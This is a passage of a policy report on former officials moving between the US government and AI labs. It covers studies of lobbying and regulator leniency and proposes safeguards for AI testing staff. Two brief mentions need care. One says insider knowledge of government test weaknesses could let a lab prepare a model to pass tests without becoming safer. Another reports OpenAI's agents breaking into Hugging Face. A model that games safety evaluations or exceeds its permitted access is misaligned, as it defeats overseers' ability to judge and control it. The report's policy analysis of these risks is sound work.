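*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covers a much larger group, about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. It classifies lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

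When politicians moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to them tended to start working on that committee's subjects. A lobbyist who follows a politician from health to defence is probably not selling deep knowledge of health.

But expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly had ties to lobbyists from their own party. About 17 percent of the non-specialists connected to a politician came from the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. One would expect this if politicians also wanted reliable information and were willing to get it from opponents.

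Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. A lobbyist with a relevant connection raised the price of a team's work by 8 to 10 percent, while a relevant specialist raised it by 3 to 5 percent. Among the backgrounds that Bertrand and colleagues compared, White House experience carried the highest premium. A team made up entirely of people with that experience cost roughly 20 percent more than a team with none. This premium doesn't show whether clients were paying for contacts or knowledge, because a White House job provides both.

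Donations only roughly show who knows whom, and the price data cover only outside lobbying firms. Still, two teams using different methods found that contacts have a value of their own.

These results apply most directly to the firms that lobby for Anthropic, where most of the named lobbyists once worked in Congress or the White House. They apply less to Ball, who doesn't lobby, or to a former official who designs safety tests.

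If contacts lose value when the boss leaves office, a political appointee who left with President Biden in January 2025 had few contacts to offer in the Trump White House. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have hired dozens of former Biden officials between them. The labs may have wanted their knowledge, or their ties to career civil servants and members of Congress who stayed. They may also expect these hires to be useful under the next Democratic administration.

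The public doesn't necessarily lose when companies pay a lot for contacts. A contact may only get a company's lobbyist a meeting to make a correct argument about a badly drafted bill. The harm is easier to see when an official has skewed a decision in a company's favor.

### How officials behave before they leave

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looks for biased decisions at the US patent office. Patent examiners suit such a study because each makes many separate decisions, and the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field. Many examiners later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications.

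In just over a million decisions, examiners who later joined a law firm approved 12.6 to 17.6 percent more applications from that firm than from others. The gap was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and the overall approval rate was 63 percent.

An innocent explanation could be that examiners prefer to work for firms that send them good applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that might have hired an examiner but didn't. Approval rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Their leniency towards the firms that hired them was greatest in years when such firms were recruiting heavily.

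The patents themselves looked weaker, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than others. This suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The finding comes closer than anything else in this research to meeting Wei and colleagues' strict definition of capture, because it shows both a worse public decision and a way the company influenced it.

Tabakovic and Wollmann did not conclude that the government should ban such moves. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They also stressed that the pattern in the data does not require a secret deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce it too.

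A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, points partly the other way. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them later left for private law firms.

deHaan and colleagues measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC won, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages, in cases that involved damages, than those who did not. On the other two measures there was no clear difference.

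The results were clearest for lawyers who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. The more specialised the future employer, the tougher the lawyer had been. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the range of specialisation, joining one three-quarters of the way up was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

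That fits the idea that officials work hard to show future employers how good they are. But enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers who left for these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firm had many former SEC staff. In those cases, contacts may have mattered more to the employer.

The study's biggest gap is cases the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could quietly drop an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of dropped investigations. The researchers tried to check this indirectly by looking at heavily reported cases, which are harder to drop, and found no sign of leniency in them. They could not study rule-making or senior officials. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group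 did not disagree with the findings, but he doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

The patent and SEC results are compatible. A firm that files patents benefits when an examiner approves its applications, and the examiner knows which firm filed each one. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants to hire a skilled opponent, and winning hard cases is the best way for an SEC official to show that skill. So when an official takes a job in industry, it helps to ask what the employer would have wanted the official to do while in government.

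The rank of the person moving also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes research on how opinions of the revolving door vary by agency. It cites Randall and Thomas, who argued in 2019 that hiring and departures among the heads of SEC divisions may expose the regulator to cultural bias. DeHaan's team found little harm among the SEC's trial lawyers, but they could not see how the agency chose its cases, which division heads influence.

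Private certifiers of the kind Ball proposed would have the same problem. Credit rating agencies are private companies that compete for business, and their analysts sometimes leave for the firms they rate. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe two studies of this. In one, analysts rated firms they later joined slightly higher, by about a tenth of the normal variation in ratings. The other found an effect of about the same size, but the analysts who moved were also more accurate overall. Competition between certifiers might keep such a bias small, but their staff would still see the labs as possible employers.

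### What studies of AI policy have measured

Research on influence over AI policy is newer and has mostly asked how companies exert it, not how much a decision changed.

Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers think about, was the most frequently mentioned channel for industry influence in the 17 expert interviews by Wei and colleagues. It came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Deference to high-status people and influence over the media came up in seven each.

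The revolving door is not among these six most common answers, which is a reason to be cautious about treating hiring as the industry's main route to influence. But the number of experts who raised a channel doesn't measure its power, and 17 people are too few to rank channels with any confidence. Hiring can also work through the other channels. A former official may help to set an agenda, and people in a meeting may defer to them because of their old title. The paper appeared in 2024, before the high-profile hires of 2026.

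The 2026 study by Birhane and colleagues catalogued methods of influence, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The study has a different weakness in that the researchers took their examples from news articles, so they could record only influence that a reporter had noticed. A former official's private advice to a lobbyist would rarely appear in those articles.

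*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one route for influencing policy, the written comments that anyone can send to a US agency about a proposed rule or a request for information. Critics have suggested that companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators through these comments. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited.

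In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Businesses also relied more on websites than on research or law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

A citation count is a rough measure of information, since one unpublished test result from a lab may be worth more to a regulator than 20 references. The business group also includes every kind of company, not just frontier labs. Even so, the study suggests that if AI companies have an information advantage, they mostly use it outside the public record. They may use it in private meetings, and a former official knows how to get those meetings and what to bring. Tran's team mentions lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress as other routes,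 but did not study staff moves.

None of these studies compares decisions by officials who later joined an AI company with decisions by officials who did not. Judgments about how the hiring itself affects AI policy still depend on evidence from other fields.

### How far the older findings apply to AI

The table matches each of the main studies with the nearest group of people in AI.

| Study | People studied | Closest match in AI | Main difference |
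|---|---|---|---|
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Former congressional staff at lobbying firms | Anthropic's outside lobbyists | Small, though the labs also hire many people who never lobby |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Federal lobbyists of all kinds | All lobbyists for the labs | AI is more technical than most subjects, so expertise may earn more |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Staff of the Commerce testing centre | The centre tests a small number of models and does not license them |
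| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Lawyers who enforce AI laws | Few AI cases have reached court |

The results on lobbying apply best to AI companies, because these companies hire the same kinds of lobbyists as everyone else, often from the same firms. The results on officials' conduct are harder to apply, for three reasons.

Researchers could detect leniency among patent examiners because an examiner who is generous to one law firm can still be strict with hundreds of others. AI has far fewer employers. Someone who tests frontier models for the government has perhaps half a dozen labs to choose from and might be glad to work at any of them. If the hope of a job made that person lenient, the leniency could extend to every company the government tests, leaving no strictly treated group for comparison. The bias could therefore be larger than in patents and also harder to detect.

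Having few potential employers can also encourage officials to be tough, because the labs are fierce rivals and a tester who exposes a serious flaw in one company's model may become more attractive to another. A lab that wants someone to find faults in its own models has reason to hire a tough tester, just as a defence law firm has reason to hire a tough SEC lawyer, but a lab that wants someone to reassure officials does not. An official's conduct in office may therefore depend on which of these jobs they hope to get.

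AI also has few official decisions to study. By the usual statistical rule, a researcher would need more than 300 decisions by officials who later joined a lab, and about as many by officials who did not, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap in approval rates, such as 63 percent against 73. The US government won't have tested that many frontier models for years. Its testers also don't approve or reject models, so any leniency would show up as a milder phrase in a report or a test that nobody ran. A lack of statistical evidence that AI testers favour future employers is therefore almost no evidence that they don't, and that will remain true for a long time.

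The third reason is that few people have the expertise. Each departure does more harm to the government because a replacement is hard to find, but forbidding departures would also do more harm. Patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and Tabakovic and Wollmann put starting pay for patent attorneys at up to $160,000. The gap between a government salary and a frontier lab's is probably much wider, so an AI researcher who could never go back to industry would give up far more by joining the government than a patent examiner under the same restriction.

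None of this research covers people who write general policy. The patent and SEC studies are about officials who decide individual cases, and deHaan's team explicitly excluded rule-making. Evidence about patent examiners cannot show whether someone who drafts a national AI strategy will tilt it towards a future employer.

For an individual official who drafted a policy, a reader can compare the final text with what the official argued before taking office and what the future employer was asking the government for. It would be suspicious if the policy moved away from the official's earlier views and towards the employer's requests, especially if the official was already discussing a job there. Most of this comparison is possible in Ball's case because he published a great deal before joining the White House.

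Ball also wrote that he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months when OpenAI asked whether he was interested. If so, he began thinking about it well after leaving the White House, which makes a deal with OpenAI during his time there unlikely. He may still have known while in office, like anyone with his skills, that AI companies might one day want to hire him.

### Into the government's testing centre and back

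The need for scarce expertise conflicts most directly with the need for independence at the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its staff must be able to find dangerous abilities in a model that even its developers may not fully understand, and people who have worked at the labs are the most likely to know how.

Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. He worked at OpenAI in the mid-2010s, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In 2024 he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to join the government centre, where he led AI safety work and designed and ran tests of the leading companies' models. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed him to the board of its non-profit foundation, which oversees the business, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

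Before joining the government, Christiano had worked for one of the companies he would test and had helped oversee another. He had also once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A critic could reasonably ask whether he would be as hard on these companies as on Google or Meta.

The best available evidence on such arrivals is mildly reassuring. deHaan's team found no consistent difference between the cases of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of other lawyers. But that part of the study covered only 195 lawyer-case pairings, and none of those lawyers ran the SEC. The person who designs a test has more influence than someone who applies it, because a danger the test doesn't cover won't appear in anyone's results.

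Governments also run a risk if they do without such people. A government tester who has never worked with a frontier model may accept a lab's explanation for a strange result because they can't think of another. Ball warned about this deference in 2025, and technical experts inside government are the most obvious remedy. Although he had doubts about a central regulator, Ball wrote in the same paper that the US and UK institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable staff. He credited people who were willing to accept government pay and slow hiring for the sake of public service.

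Recruits can also come from universities and independent evaluators, which train people to test models. But these groups overlap with the labs. METR, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, began as part of the centre Christiano founded. It published its findings in August 2026, a month before OpenAI announced his appointment. Nothing public suggests that the connection affected the report. Still, a rule against hiring anyone with ties to a lab would exclude much of the field.

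Christiano's return to OpenAI raises a different problem because, according to Financial News, he remains a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department office. He will stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

That promise covers the most obvious conflict but leaves others. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, so it could gain from a harsh government report on a rival's model. It would also have a stake in a testing standard that all the labs had to meet, even one that never mentioned OpenAI. If Christiano counts as a government employee, section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that also covers job talks, may require him to stay out of some of this work. The law applies to organisations that an official serves as a director, and it can cover a matter that focuses on a small group of companies. An ethics officer would want the recusal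 in writing, including whether it covers rivals' models and shared standards.

Christiano also brings OpenAI knowledge of how the government's tests work and where they are weak. A lab could use that knowledge to prepare a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or to find problems before the government does. The appointment alone doesn't show which use OpenAI had in mind.

As a director of OpenAI's foundation, Christiano has the experience to tell whether a safety test was thorough, which few company directors could do. He also has a formal role in overseeing OpenAI's managers, whereas Ball works for one of them. If the public's main concern is that OpenAI might release a dangerous model, Christiano may do more good on the board than he could as one of several government advisers.

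The government has lost most of Christiano's time. Academics and policy experts quoted by Financial News were worried about this kind of brain drain. Two days before Christiano's appointment, Matt Clifford, a British venture capitalist, stepped down as chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and joined Anthropic. The Commerce centre's budget is too small to match the labs' pay. Each such departure leaves the centre more dependent on what the companies choose to tell it, even if the person who left did nothing wrong.

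Outsiders can check the Commerce centre for bias by comparing its results with those of an independent evaluator or another government that tested the same model. A single disagreement would mean little, since the tests may differ. But there would be good reason to suspect leniency if the centre repeatedly missed serious problems that the others found in models from companies that then hired its staff. The comparison depends on the centre publishing enough detail and can't reveal a danger that every tester missed.

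On the present evidence, recruiting testers from the labs seems worth the risk, because a centre without them could miss what matters even if it were independent. Recruiting them requires letting them return to the labs later. Holding posts on both sides at once is harder to justify. If Christiano gave up his official role, the government could still ask him for technical advice, and it would then treat it as advice from a director of OpenAI's foundation.

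## Choosing safeguards for governments and companies

Rules on the revolving door can reduce favouritism, but they also make government jobs less attractive to people with good offers elsewhere. Researchers have measured both effects for cooling-off periods but know much less about the other safeguards.

### Longer cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a former official's contacts less valuable, because colleagues leave while the official waits. Most senior federal officials wait one year. Florida's six-year lobbying ban is the strictest of any state, according to *From Politician to Lobbyist*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research.

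The best evidence on longer bans comes from state legislatures. Forty states had adopted revolving-door laws by December 2025, at different times. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compares states that had adopted a law with states that had not yet done so or never did.

Before the laws, 6.1 percent of former legislators registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office, and 9.4 percent did so within two years. The laws cut these shares by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points, respectively. Some of the drop is automatic, since legislators who obey a one-year ban can't register within a year. The registers also miss former legislators who advise lobbyists without becoming lobbyists themselves.

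The laws also discouraged people from running for office. About 15 percent fewer new candidates entered races, and the chance that a candidate ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31 percent. The number of new candidates fell most among independents and moderates, perhaps because people with strong ideological motives care less about what they will earn after leaving office. The results on candidates' education were mixed.

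These numbers don't apply directly to AI policy because appointed officials don't run for election. However, the deterrent could be stronger in AI policy because labs pay much more than government does.

It's less clear that the bans improve public decisions. Fisman and colleagues cite research that found rules for utility regulators had little effect on electricity prices. They also cite research that found rules for officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence.

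### Staying just below the pay threshold

The federal one-year ban depends mainly on pay, so officials can avoid it by earning slightly less. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) looked for people doing this in about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021.

If nobody cared about the ban, the number of employees at each salary would change smoothly around the threshold. The researchers estimated that smooth pattern for 166 agencies, allowing for the usual clusters at the top of each pay grade. In 33 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), more people than expected earned just below the threshold and fewer than expected earned just above it. Some were giving up about $6,400 a year to stay below it. When the researchers repeated the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed the same excess just below it.

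The SEC provides the most convincing test because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2014. They began to cluster below the threshold only when the exemption ended.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also checked whether the ban changed how SEC enforcement lawyers worked. They compared lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above the threshold with those who earned up to $5,000 below it, before and after 2014. Once the ban applied, the lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions relative to those below. This suggests that the prospect of an unrestricted job had made some lawyers lenient. That does not fit easily with the finding by deHaan's team that SEC lawyers who left for private firms had often been tougher.

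However, the result is based on few people. Only about 17 percent of the yearly observations were above the threshold, and the share was even smaller after 2014. Lawyers who accepted a raise despite the ban may also have had no plans to leave.

The researchers then built a model to estimate the effects of other rules. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of government workers by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These effects are small, partly because staff can stay below the threshold. The model also relies on an assumption, rather than a measurement, of how strongly people respond to lifetime pay. It counts workers but doesn't account for their quality, so the loss of an agency's three best AI testers would appear only as a small drop in headcount.

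Staff in Congress behave in the same way. A 2007 law strengthened enforcement of their one-year ban, which also depends on pay. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* covers 59,471 full-time staff between 2001 and 2016. Before the law took effect, there was no unusual difference between the number of staff paid just below the threshold and the number paid just above it. Afterwards, about 18 percent more were just below it than just above it. The difference was roughly twice as large in the Senate, where the ban is wider, as in the House.

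Staff whose pay dropped below the threshold were also about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists by the end of the next year, compared with an average annual rate of 1.5 percent. One former employee had asked for a smaller raise to avoid "this extra lobbying ban".

A longer ban with the same threshold would give people more reason to stay below it. Congress could instead define the ban by duties, so that it applied to anyone who designs tests for frontier models or drafts rules for the companies that train them. This would cover junior staff who write important policies, though it would also deter some of them from taking the job. Agencies could evade the rule by writing vague job descriptions. An inspector could detect this by comparing the descriptions with the names on drafts and test plans.

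### Bans on behind-the-scenes work

According to Public Citizen's *Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland Lead the Way*, cooling-off periods have a serious gap because former officials can still direct a lobbying campaign behind the scenes.

There is some evidence that such help is valuable. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio think this reflects the regulator's knowledge, which a ban on contact doesn't restrict. But a company might also hire a former regulator because it already plans to bid for more contracts, so the appointment may not be why it wins them.

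The For the People Act, a 2021 bill that never became law, proposed a wider ban. According to RepresentUs (2021), it would have doubled the cooling-off period to two years and extended it to lobbying work that helps other people contact the former official's agency.

How much useful work a ban blocks depends on its wording. A ban on all advice about their old agency's work could stop former government testers from helping a lab find dangerous abilities in its own models. A ban only on advice about how to influence the agency would still allow most of that work.

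It would still be very hard to enforce, because a former official can give such advice over lunch. Signs of a breach include lobbyists who suddenly know about unpublished drafts, or who start approaching an obscure official just as that official takes over a file. To make evasion riskier, the law could require both the employer and the former official to sign a yearly statement that the former official has given no such advice.

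### Publishing job talks, recusals and meetings

Bans that take effect after officials leave government do little to stop them from going easy on a company while hoping for a job there. Agencies could make such cases easier to spot by publishing officials' notices of job talks and their recusals within 30 days after they leave. Publishing these records earlier would expose officials who only considered leaving, and some would stop reporting early talks.

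An official could avoid reporting job talks by keeping conversations with a lab vague until after leaving, or by having a friend talk to the lab instead. If an official joins a lab within days of leaving and the agency received no notice of job talks, a reporter should ask when the first conversation took place.

By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, abolished a rule in September 2026 that required former employees to seek its clearance for some work. The rule had also made their applications public. The Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) gives as reasons that the rule duplicated other laws, that it discouraged economists and technologists from joining, and that an approval might have given a former employee a defence against prosecution.

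The last problem is simpler to fix, because an agency can publish a person's restrictions without approving anything. Congressional officers already do something similar under the 2007 law, notifying departing staff of their restrictions and posting the details publicly.

Meeting logs would address private access by having officials record the date, company and subject whenever a former colleague contacted them on an employer's behalf. This would take time and might discourage useful technical conversations, which the Commerce testing centre needs to have with every lab. A log limited to discussions of policy, contracts and the wording of test reports would interfere less. People could evade the log by using personal phones, talking at social events or sending another employee. A journalist could look for gaps by comparing the log with official calendars and lobbying reports.

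Recusals also matter for people who come from industry. Research on the SEC's reviews of company filings suggests that one- and two-year rules may underestimate how long professional loyalties last, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* Those loyalties weaken as people gain experience in government. A tester hired from an AI lab could therefore start with other companies' models and wait several years before testing the former employer's.

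### Better pay and fixed-term posts

Better government pay would reduce the pressure on staff to leave and help the government judge a lab's claims for itself. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995, so that lawmakers have their own experts to ask.

Even a moderate raise might persuade some people to stay for another year or two, but it could also push them above the pay threshold for the one-year ban. Some might then refuse the raise, as staff in Congress did, unless the government also changed the threshold.

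Fixed-term posts of perhaps three years would suit experts who want to serve without giving up their careers. But everyone in such a post will soon need another job. A lab could take advantage of this by promising to rehire someone, or by letting them keep shares that gain value while they test its models. Ethics officers should ask about both before the person starts.

It would help to know where such people usually go. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officials who had led their agencies' work on AI, and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers. That is mildly reassuring, though the group is small and managing an agency's use of AI is a different job from testing frontier models.

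### An official who writes AI testing policy

Suppose an official at the Commerce testing centre is drafting a policy on how the government tests frontier models. She also negotiated one lab's testing agreement. She earns enough to count as "senior" and files public financial disclosures. On March 1, 2027, that lab emails her.

The stricter rule in the table combines three of the options above: a two-year cooling-off period that doesn't depend on pay, a ban on helping colleagues contact the old agency, and publication of job-talk notices and recusals within 30 days of departure.

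| Date | Event | Present law | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The lab asks if she would consider a job | If she refuses, she can carry on as before | The same |
| March 3 | She suggests talking once the policy is finished | She must stop working on matters that affect the lab | The same |
| March 15 | They discuss salary | She must notify her ethics office by March 18 | The same |
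| April 30 | She leaves government | The agency need not publish the notice | The agency publishes the notice and her recusal by May 30 |
| May 3 | She joins the lab's policy unit | She can advise its lobbyists but not contact her old agency | She can do neither |
| April 30, 2028 | One year after she left | She can contact the agency about general policy | Both bans continue |
| April 30, 2029 | Two years after she left | The bar on other matters under her responsibility ends | That bar ends, as do both bans |

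She is most likely to misjudge March 3. Under the ethics rules, a reply that postpones the conversation with the lab is not a refusal, though she may think it is. Since the policy concerns only a handful of companies, she probably has to stop drafting it that day.

Recusal also has a drawback, because the government loses the policy's main author halfway through the work. A lab that disliked her draft could even get her taken off it by making her an attractive job offer, unless she turned the offer down. Her manager should have someone ready to take over.

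Under either rule, she is permanently barred from representing the lab to the government on the testing agreement she negotiated. She can lobby Congress about testing from her first day and help the lab design safer models. If her salary had been just below the threshold, current law would also have let her call her old agency on May 3 about the testing policy.

### What companies can do

A lab could publish the terms of a former official's job without waiting for Congress, including the manager, the duties, any ban on contact and the matters the person must avoid. This would answer many of the questions that Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI left open. But it would also reveal something about the company's plans, and lawyers would be tempted to write the terms so broadly that they ruled nothing out. If the person later appeared at a meeting outside those terms, the company should have to explain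 when the job changed.

A lab could also bar former officials from contacting their old offices for two years, regardless of their former salary. The conditions Britain set for Rishi Sunak are a useful model because they covered more than contact. Lawyers already work under a comparable system, in which professional rules in Washington, D.C. in effect require law firms to screen former government lawyers from some matters, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*.

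A company that adopted such a rule would lose some of the access it may have been paying for, while rivals without one kept theirs. It could get around the rule by having an outside lobbying firm use the former official's advice, so the rule should cover those firms too. A new lobbying contract aimed at the official's old agency would be a reason to check whether this was happening.

Keeping policy staff away from government sales would stop someone from shaping what agencies want to buy and then selling it to them. The concern extends beyond frontier labs. Wilkinson (2026), in *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS*, reports that experts think technology leaders at the Department of Homeland Security tested ethical and legal limits through their ties to contractors.

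Separating the policy unit from government sales has a drawback, because people who understand an agency can stop a company from selling it something unsuitable. A company could also easily fake the separation by giving the two roles different titles but the same manager. A better test of separation is whether anyone in the policy unit earns a bonus from government sales or attends meetings about bids.

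Finally, a company could make members of an oversight body wait a year before joining its management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who went straight from Anthropic's trust to its global affairs post, would have had to wait until the summer of 2027. Anthropic would have lost a strong candidate during its disputes with the government, and such a rule might deter some people from becoming trustees. The rule should also forbid paid advisory contracts during that year, because they would defeat its purpose.

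A company that finds a full year too burdensome could at least require trustees to report their first conversation about a job, stay out of the trust's decisions from then on, and let the trust publish the date of that conversation. This would impose almost no burden, and it would have settled the main doubt about Cuéllar's move.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The main federal proposals apply to every industry. The one most relevant to the labs is H.R. 8544, introduced in the House in April 2026. It would ban former senior executive-branch officials from lobbying for five years, and from ever lobbying for foreign governments, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8544* (2026). Had it applied to Driscoll, he probably could not have lobbied until September 2031, though he might still have been free to advise OpenAI's lobbyists.

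The U.S. Senate's *Close the Revolving Door Act of 2025* (2025) would permanently ban former members of Congress from lobbying Congress. It would also create a joint online database of lobbyists, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide greater controls and restrictions on revolving door lobbying*. The database could make former officials easier to find.

The BLAST Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2026, would also permanently ban former members of Congress from lobbying. Senator Warren's office (2026) says it would cover lobbying contacts by people who avoid registering. Common Dreams reports that deliberate violations could bring up to five years in prison. Neither bill's ban on former members would have affected Ball or Driscoll, since neither served in Congress.

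The main objection to such long bans is that contacts lose value with time, so the first year or two probably bring most of the benefit, while people deciding whether to enter public service must weigh the whole ban. The findings of Fisman and colleagues make that a serious concern, although most of the laws they studied imposed much shorter bans. A lifetime ban is also more open to a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government.

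None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. A new bill would do more about AI companies hiring officials if it tied a two-year ban to the officials' duties, covered help with lobbying their former agency, and exempted technical safety work.
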